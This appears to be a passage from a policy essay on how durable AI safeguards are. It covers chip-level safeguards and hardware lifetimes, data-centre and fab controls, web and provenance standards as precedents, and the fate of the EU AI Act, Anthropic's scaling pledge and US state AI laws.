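For a safeguard, a chip's life lasts until nobody runs it any more, which is probably towards the longer end of these estimates. Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, which gives a retirement rate of 20 percent a year. The table shows the result after two years under other assumptions.

| Average life of a chip | Original unprotected power remaining | Protected share, no growth | Protected share, 2.3-fold growth | Protected share, 2.5-fold growth | Protected share, 3-fold growth |
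|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 37% | 63% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| 5 years | 67% | 33% | 87% | 89% | 93% |
| 8 years | 78% | 22% | 85% | 88% | 91% |
| 100 years (breakage of 1% a year only) | 98% | 2% | 81% | 84% | 89% |

While the stock of chips grows at recent rates, their average lifespan has little effect on the protected share but a large effect on how much unprotected computing power remains. If growth stops, lifespan has a large effect on both. Epoch AI warns that the growth may not last, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

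The formula doesn't account for age. Most chips are young, because the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so the formula probably also puts their retirement too early. Epoch AI assumes that lifetimes cluster around five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If so, about 88 percent of the original power would remain after two years, instead of 67 percent, and the protected share would be 86 percent.

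### What a high percentage can hide

Nvidia's Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100, made up 87 percent of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2022 but only 21 percent two years later, because the company had sold so many newer Hopper chips. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the total power of the Ampere chips in use rose by about a tenth over the same period, since customers were still installing them in early 2023. These estimates are rough, but the old chips were clearly still in use.

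For car exhaust, the share of cars replaced is a reasonable guide to the benefit. People breathe a mixture of what all the cars nearby emit, so replacing most of the dirty ones removes most of the pollution, and the few that remain do limited harm. Some risks from AI depend instead on whether anyone has enough unprotected chips in one place. If a rule had taken effect when the stock was 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million would still be unprotected two years later. That is enough for more than 130 clusters of 100,000 H100s, each roughly the size that developers use to train a leading model.

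Most of those chips would belong to companies that governments can find and inspect. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Smuggled chips are harder to find and inspect, but they are a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. If every other chip in the world had a safeguard, the protected share would be about 97 percent, but the remaining 3 percent could still fill six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. The protected share alone is therefore a poor measure of the remaining risk, although smugglers' customers would find it difficult to bring the chips together and connect them unnoticed.

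### Better methods make old chips more useful

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold a year, each old chip can do nine times as much after two years. The 67 percent of original chips that are left can then do about six times as much as the whole stock could when the rule began.

The threefold figure is close to a common estimate for training. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance at predicting text halves about every eight months. Their range was roughly 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

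| Yearly fall in computation needed | H100s needed in two years to match 100,000 today | What the remaining old chips can do, compared with the whole original stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 31,000 | 2.2 times as much |
| 3-fold | 11,000 | 6 times as much |
| 5.3-fold | 3,600 | 19 times as much |

Estimates for running a finished model vary far more. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. These declines also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, so they overstate what the owner of an old chip gains. At the low end, analysts at Alpine Macro estimate that better software has made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). That is only about 15 to 25 percent a year, but it leaves out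 improvements to the models themselves.

Old chips cannot use every improvement. Some recent gains came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, which makes newer chips faster but doesn't speed up many older ones. The newest chips also move data better. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Comparing chips only by operations per second therefore makes old ones look more useful for running agents than they are.

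A more basic objection is that the leading developers keep using more computation. The amount they use to train their newest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading training run in two years would use about 25 times as much as one today. Someone whose old cluster could train a leading model now would then have a twenty-fifth of the computation the leaders use, even if every chip still worked. Better methods would not close the gap, because the leaders can use them too.

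Both trends are real. Old chips become less useful each year to someone who wants the most capable model, but more useful to someone who needs only a fixed capability, which is the distinction Toner draws. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year, the smuggled chips still working after two years could match what about 40 clusters of 100,000 H100s can do today, up from six.

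### A safeguard can disappear as fast as it spread

If manufacturers dropped the safeguard after two years, when it covered 89 percent of computing power, it would cover about 10 percent two years later, assuming the same rates of growth and retirement. In the building example, the protected share fell from 26 to 19 percent in the 20 years after repeal.

Safeguards could also disappear from chips without a repeal, because each new design gives the manufacturer a chance to leave them out. AI developers likewise have to decide about refusals again for each new model. Nvidia began shipping Hopper chips in late 2022, had moved most of its sales to the next generation, Blackwell, by the spring of 2025, and has recently started shipping Rubin. Engineers can usually copy a working circuit into the next design, so keeping a safeguard should cost less than creating it did. But a customer who disliked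 it could press for its removal every couple of years.

Unleaded petrol was harder to abandon because the cars that needed it stayed on the road for a decade or more. Protected chips would soon make up too small a share of the chips in use to keep a safeguard in place the same way, unless customers had come to depend on it, as they may on attestation.

### Longer-lived places for a safeguard

A data centre usually outlasts several generations of chips. The Jakarta Post says companies often spread the cost of the buildings over about 40 years. Microsoft recently raised its own figure from 15 years to 25, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. The same article cites Uptime Institute research that found an average operating life of 11.3 years. Even the shortest of these periods is more than twice the five years that Epoch AI assumes for a chip.

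Data centers could have safeguards that do not depend on the chip's design, such as secure rooms, seals on equipment and an agreed right for inspectors to enter and count the machines. These would stay in place when the chips were replaced, although an operator could still break a seal or refuse entry. Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and permits, according to its *AI data centers* page. But the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a rule that covered only existing sites would soon miss much of the world's computing power.

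Power connections are another place to attach conditions, since utilities generally expect substations and lines to last for decades. A utility could report any customer drawing enough electricity for a large cluster, or a government could make the connection depend on an inspection. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total power draw at roughly twice that of its chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore need about 200 megawatts.

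An electricity meter can't show what the chips are calculating, and a fixed power threshold would weaken over time. Leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year, so after two years a 200-megawatt site could do about twice as much. If methods also improved threefold each year, it could achieve about 18 times as much. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would catch more ordinary factories and data centres.

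Chip factories may be the most useful of these places, because nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A factory could give each chip a unique identifier, count the chips it makes so that inspectors can compare the total with sales, and refuse to make any design that lacks an agreed security feature. Nvidia could not escape such a rule by changing supplier, because no other manufacturer could replace TSMC quickly.

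TSMC could stop adding the safeguard as soon as the rule ended, and protected chips would then be replaced at the usual rate, so the factory's long life would not preserve the safeguard by itself. A rule at TSMC would, however, let governments supervise one company instead of thousands of chip owners. It would not cover Huawei's chips, about 6 percent of those sold in 2025, because they come from a separate manufacturing chain.

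## Whether standards, audits and laws can entrench AI safeguards

A rule that made TSMC refuse to make chips that lack an agreed security feature would need a precise description of that feature. Governments usually leave such details to a technical standard, a document in which specialists set out how a product must perform or how a company must test it. Most standards are formally voluntary.

A standard becomes binding in practice when people who ignore it lose something. A law may refer to it, as state laws in the US do when they adopt a model building code. Large buyers may insist on it and ask for a certificate from an independent tester. Card networks such as Visa require shops to follow a security standard called PCI DSS, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. Insurers may charge more for customers who don't comply. A product that departs from the standard may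 also not work with everyone else's products, in which case nobody has to inspect for compliance.

### How encryption became normal on the web

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. It keeps anyone between the browser and the site from reading or altering a page, and it confirms that the page comes from the site in the address bar. A site needs a certificate to offer HTTPS, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site.

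For years, mainly banks and shops used HTTPS, because certificates cost money and had to be installed and renewed by hand. According to Google, HTTPS accounted for roughly 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by 2020. Most of the sites that switched did so without any law requiring it.

In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began offering the public free certificates, which websites need for encrypted connections. Software could install and renew them automatically. Browser makers gave site owners reasons to use encryption that could appeal even to those who didn't care about security. In 2015 and 2016 Chrome stopped letting unencrypted pages use a visitor's camera, microphone or location, which a site might need, for example, to show visitors where they are on a map. The main browsers also supported HTTP/2, a faster version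 of the web's HTTP protocol, only over encrypted connections.

Chrome added warnings later and in steps. In January 2017 it began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. By then more than two thirds of Chrome's traffic on Windows and Android was encrypted. In 2015 the same warning would have appeared on most pages, and people would have learned to ignore it. Because these changes overlapped, their effects are hard to separate.

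Dropping HTTPS is also awkward. A site's owner can choose to lock it in immediately by instructing browsers to refuse unencrypted connections to the site for a set period, often a year. If the site then dropped HTTPS, returning visitors couldn't open it until the period ran out.

A few browser makers could impose all this on millions of sites and discipline the certificate authorities, which have to pass regular audits. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, concluded that the authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a deadline for retiring a weak algorithm. Mozilla stopped trusting WoSign's new certificates and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited the company. The audits had some force because Mozilla, which had not paid for them, could reject them.

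### Labels that show where a picture came from

Content provenance is the AI measure that most obviously follows this pattern. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for recording how someone made a picture, video or sound file. A camera or program writes the record, adds a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs both. If someone alters the file without adding a new signed record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

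In 2023 Leica sold the first camera with this built in, and Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added it to some models. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches a record to every photo taken with its own camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25 attaches one to pictures edited with AI, and OpenAI attaches one to pictures its models generate. TikTok and LinkedIn began reading the records in 2024 to label AI content.

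The record often disappears when someone uploads the file. Many platforms discard the data attached to a picture, partly to save space and partly for privacy, since that data can reveal where the photo's owner lives. A screenshot doesn't include the record either. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

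A picture stripped of its record looks like any other picture without one. How suspicious a viewer should be of a missing record depends on how many genuine pictures still have theirs. Suppose one picture in ten is fake and fakes never carry a valid record.

| Genuine pictures with an intact record | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

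So few pictures are labelled today that a warning on every unlabelled one would be nearly useless, as Chrome's warning on sites without HTTPS would have been in 2015. Each platform that strips records from pictures keeps the labelled share low for everyone else. A platform loses little by stripping them, whereas a site without HTTPS lost features and visitors.

Developers can add an invisible watermark, which survives some copying and helps software find a file's provenance record when it has been removed. Starting in January 2027, a California law passed in 2025 forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping these records where keeping them is technically feasible. From 2028, it also requires makers of cameras and phones to offer them. In the European Union, providers of generative AI have had to mark artificial content in machine-readable form since August 2026, with a grace period until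 2 December for systems already on sale. But anyone running an open-weight image model can leave the marking out.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. Nikon revoked its certificates in September 2025 after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera had not taken. HTTPS has a similar limit, since fraudsters can get certificates for their own sites.

Signed AI agents may come closer to the HTTPS pattern. An agent is a program that uses websites on someone's behalf, for example to buy a ticket. In 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests so that sites could tell who operated it. If shops turned away unsigned agents, developers would need to sign their agents' requests to sell a useful product. The signature shows who is responsible for an agent but not whether it behaves safely, and shops can't enforce the rule if an unsigned agent can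 pass for a human visitor.

### What following a European standard gives a company

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on references to standards in law rather than on compatibility. According to a European Ombudsman document, the EU has often limited its product laws to essential requirements since 1985 and left the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European body has adopted at the European Commission's request. If the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers.

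According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. For example, a regulator might doubt that recruiters can properly overrule a hiring program. If the developer followed a listed standard on human oversight, the regulator has to show that the program breaks the law anyway. If it didn't, the developer has to justify its own method. The standard is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it face more work and legal risk.

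For most of the high-risk uses that the EU AI Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems instead of having an outside body certify them. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, but a developer can often avoid that by following harmonised standards in full. The law firm summary *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* on Mondaq notes that a product doesn't need an outside assessment just because it contains high-risk AI, if the rules for that product allow self-assessment.

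The European Commission requested standards to support the EU's AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its own checks. The Commission could not use the existing international standard for AI management unchanged, because that standard's goals and definitions differ from the Act's.

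The Commission listed the new standard in October 2026. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the Act's article on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes. Standards on risk management, robustness, cybersecurity and the other requested subjects are still in development. For general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini, the Commission had not even requested standards by October. It refers their developers to a code of practice, which helps them comply but gives no presumption of conformity.

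### Why Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

Before any of these laws, developers made promises of their own. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. It committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

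Anthropic (2026) found that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, particularly in biology, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible".

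Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force Anthropic to pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so. They also point out that the pledge was never absolute. The first version allowed exceptions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

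Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company would not keep, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse. Zvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund are right that an unkept promise protects nobody. But the episode also shows how little stopped Anthropic from changing this one. Anthropic kept the power to rewrite its own policy, unlike the smoker in Levin and colleagues' example, who gave her cigarettes to someone else.

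Other parts of the policy have spread. Eleven more companies adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU now require developers of the most capable models to publish one or something close to it, though they leave much of the content to the developer. California's law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Anthropic keeps the safeguards it had already built, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

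### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. Six days before that deadline, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

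The stated reasons for the delay are that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, said that the Act defines outcomes while the standards are meant to tell companies how to reach them. This is a fair reason for a delay, though the delay rewarded missed deadlines with more time.

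According to the trade association Leaseurope, the Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards were available, or on a final date at the latest. That would have let the people writing the standards, some of whom work for companies the Act regulates, influence when the duties began. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

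AI systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Building codes also exempt existing buildings, but the AI exemption goes further. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a design, it can keep selling new units under the old rules, as if a builder could keep putting up houses from an old plan. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but it gives companies some reason to avoid changing a design.

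The same regulation added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It left existing bans in place, along with most duties for general-purpose models.

### American state laws and attempts to override them

Most American AI rules with legal force come from the states. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, and New York's law on the most capable models takes effect in January 2027. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, says states have acted because Congress has not (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

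The White House prefers voluntary measures. In September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, board oversight and outside auditors. Trump said he would never "stifle" AI and called the accord "morally binding," but a court cannot enforce it.

Attempts to override state AI laws have so far either failed in Congress or bypassed it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court and withholding some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already displace some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the agency has no power to displace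 them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. The state was facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, but no court had ruled yet.

*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan congressional proposal from June 2026. The resulting FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could threaten audit laws like Illinois's, depending on how courts read "new". Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it to override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Her Republican co-author had not agreed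 to the changes by the start of December, according to Lau and colleagues.

Technology companies want a single national rule because conflicting requirements raise costs, especially for small firms. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association wants Washington to handle national risks and the states to keep control over how people use AI in areas they already oversee. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and the president can veto what passes. These obstacles make a strong federal law unlikely, but they also protect state laws from a federal override.

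| Commitment | Position in early December 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's 2023 order that developers report on large models | Revoked in January 2025 | The president |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Withdrawn in February 2026 | The company |
| White House accord | Signed, with no legal force | Any company that signed |
| Colorado's AI Act | Replaced in May 2026 | State lawmakers |
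| EU duties for high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | European Parliament and Council |
| Illinois's audits | Due from 2028 | State lawmakers or Congress |

Binding laws could still be reversed, but changing them took votes and, in the EU's case, agreement between two institutions. Colorado, the EU and Anthropic each gave up or delayed measures that had not yet taken effect, while Anthropic and the EU largely kept those already in operation. This may be partly because the future measures were usually more expensive. But a long delay before a rule applies also gives opponents time to attack it before anyone has paid to comply. Illinois's audits will face this risk until 2028.

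### Who would defend the rules

The large refiners changed sides after they had paid for equipment that a looser lead limit would have devalued. No AI company has clearly done the same yet. Anthropic supports transparency laws, but it published its own framework before those laws existed and hoped they would follow. Its support is consistent with self-interest, but it is not evidence that spending changed the company's position.

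European banks, however, welcomed the delay to the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, as Clancy reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). Many companies were still waiting for standards, so they had no finished compliance system to protect. Banks that prepared early lost part of their advantage over those that waited, and another delay would lead more banks to wait.

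Businesses that sell compliance have a more direct interest in keeping AI rules in place. An executive at Optro, which sells software for managing AI rules, told TechTarget that companies should not treat the delay as "an excuse to wait". Illinois's law will bring auditors customers, so they have reason to oppose its repeal. But an auditor paid by the developer may work harder to keep audits in place than to keep them strict. For website security certificates, browser makers corrected this weakness by rejecting bad audits. An AI audit law would need a regulator, insurer or large customer willing to do the same.

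Insurers could help if they priced safe and unsafe systems differently, as they do for houses in hurricane zones. Some are avoiding the risk instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI damage has no reason to care about AI safeguards. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company does offer insurance linked to its own standard and audits, but this market is young.

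Critics say that large developers favour regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. The relative cost of compliance partly supports this claim. A $2 million audit costs a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.02 percent of that revenue, but it costs a company with $10 million in revenue 20 percent. Large companies can also send more people to the committees that write standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make that work more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

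But the charge doesn't fit the main American disputes well. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, had asked him to veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also exempt small developers by covering only those that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

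A rule may survive because it gives established firms some benefit, as the lead limits suggest. The danger is a rule that costs newcomers a great deal but does little to reduce harm, such as one that requires paperwork without testing whether a safeguard works.

### The danger of fixing rules too early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that counts against any attempt to entrench AI rules now. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industry and daily life depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. He advised keeping early decisions easy to correct.

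A computing threshold of 10^26 training operations can cover either the largest projects or models with a particular dangerous ability, but it cannot do both for long. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year and the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold, the threshold would soon have to be much higher to cover only the largest projects and much lower to cover every model with that ability.

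| Years from now | Limit needed to cover the same ability | Limit needed to cover only the largest projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^28 |

After three years, the two limits differ by a factor of more than 3,000. A fixed limit would by then cover many ordinary projects and miss some models as capable as those it was written for. It also leaves out the extra computation a finished model can use to work through a hard question.

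Lawmakers can reduce the problem by writing the duty into law and leaving the technical settings open to change. On the web, for example, when browser makers retired the weak algorithm that WoSign had tried to keep using, sites had to replace their certificates, but nobody reopened the question of whether to encrypt. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol's adjustments changed the timetable for a duty that stayed in place.

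The EU's new ban on sexual images made without consent requires developers to take reasonable measures to prevent them. Under the regulation's preamble, those measures are judged against the state of the art. The preamble lists refusal training, filtering and data cleaning as possibilities, without requiring any of them. Developers are also expected to consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards and how they released the system. As better methods appear, developers can be required to do more without a new vote.

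The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing-power threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, and can apply the extra duties for models above the threshold to a model below it. California's officials can only recommend changes to the definitions in their law, and the legislature has to vote on them.

Flexible settings are also easier to weaken. Freitas-Groff found that adjustable policies seem to persist less. A Commission under pressure could raise the limit until it covered almost nobody, without changing the Act's wording. A law could limit this by requiring published evidence and outside review before officials loosen a setting, while letting them tighten it quickly. But some settings will turn out to be too strict, and correcting those would then take longer.

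Federal override can also entrench rules early. A three-year ban on new state duties would lock in today's rules while Congress knows little about future risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. Trahan's minimum standard would let states add duties as they learn more, but someone would have to decide whether an unfamiliar state rule was stricter than the federal one or only different.
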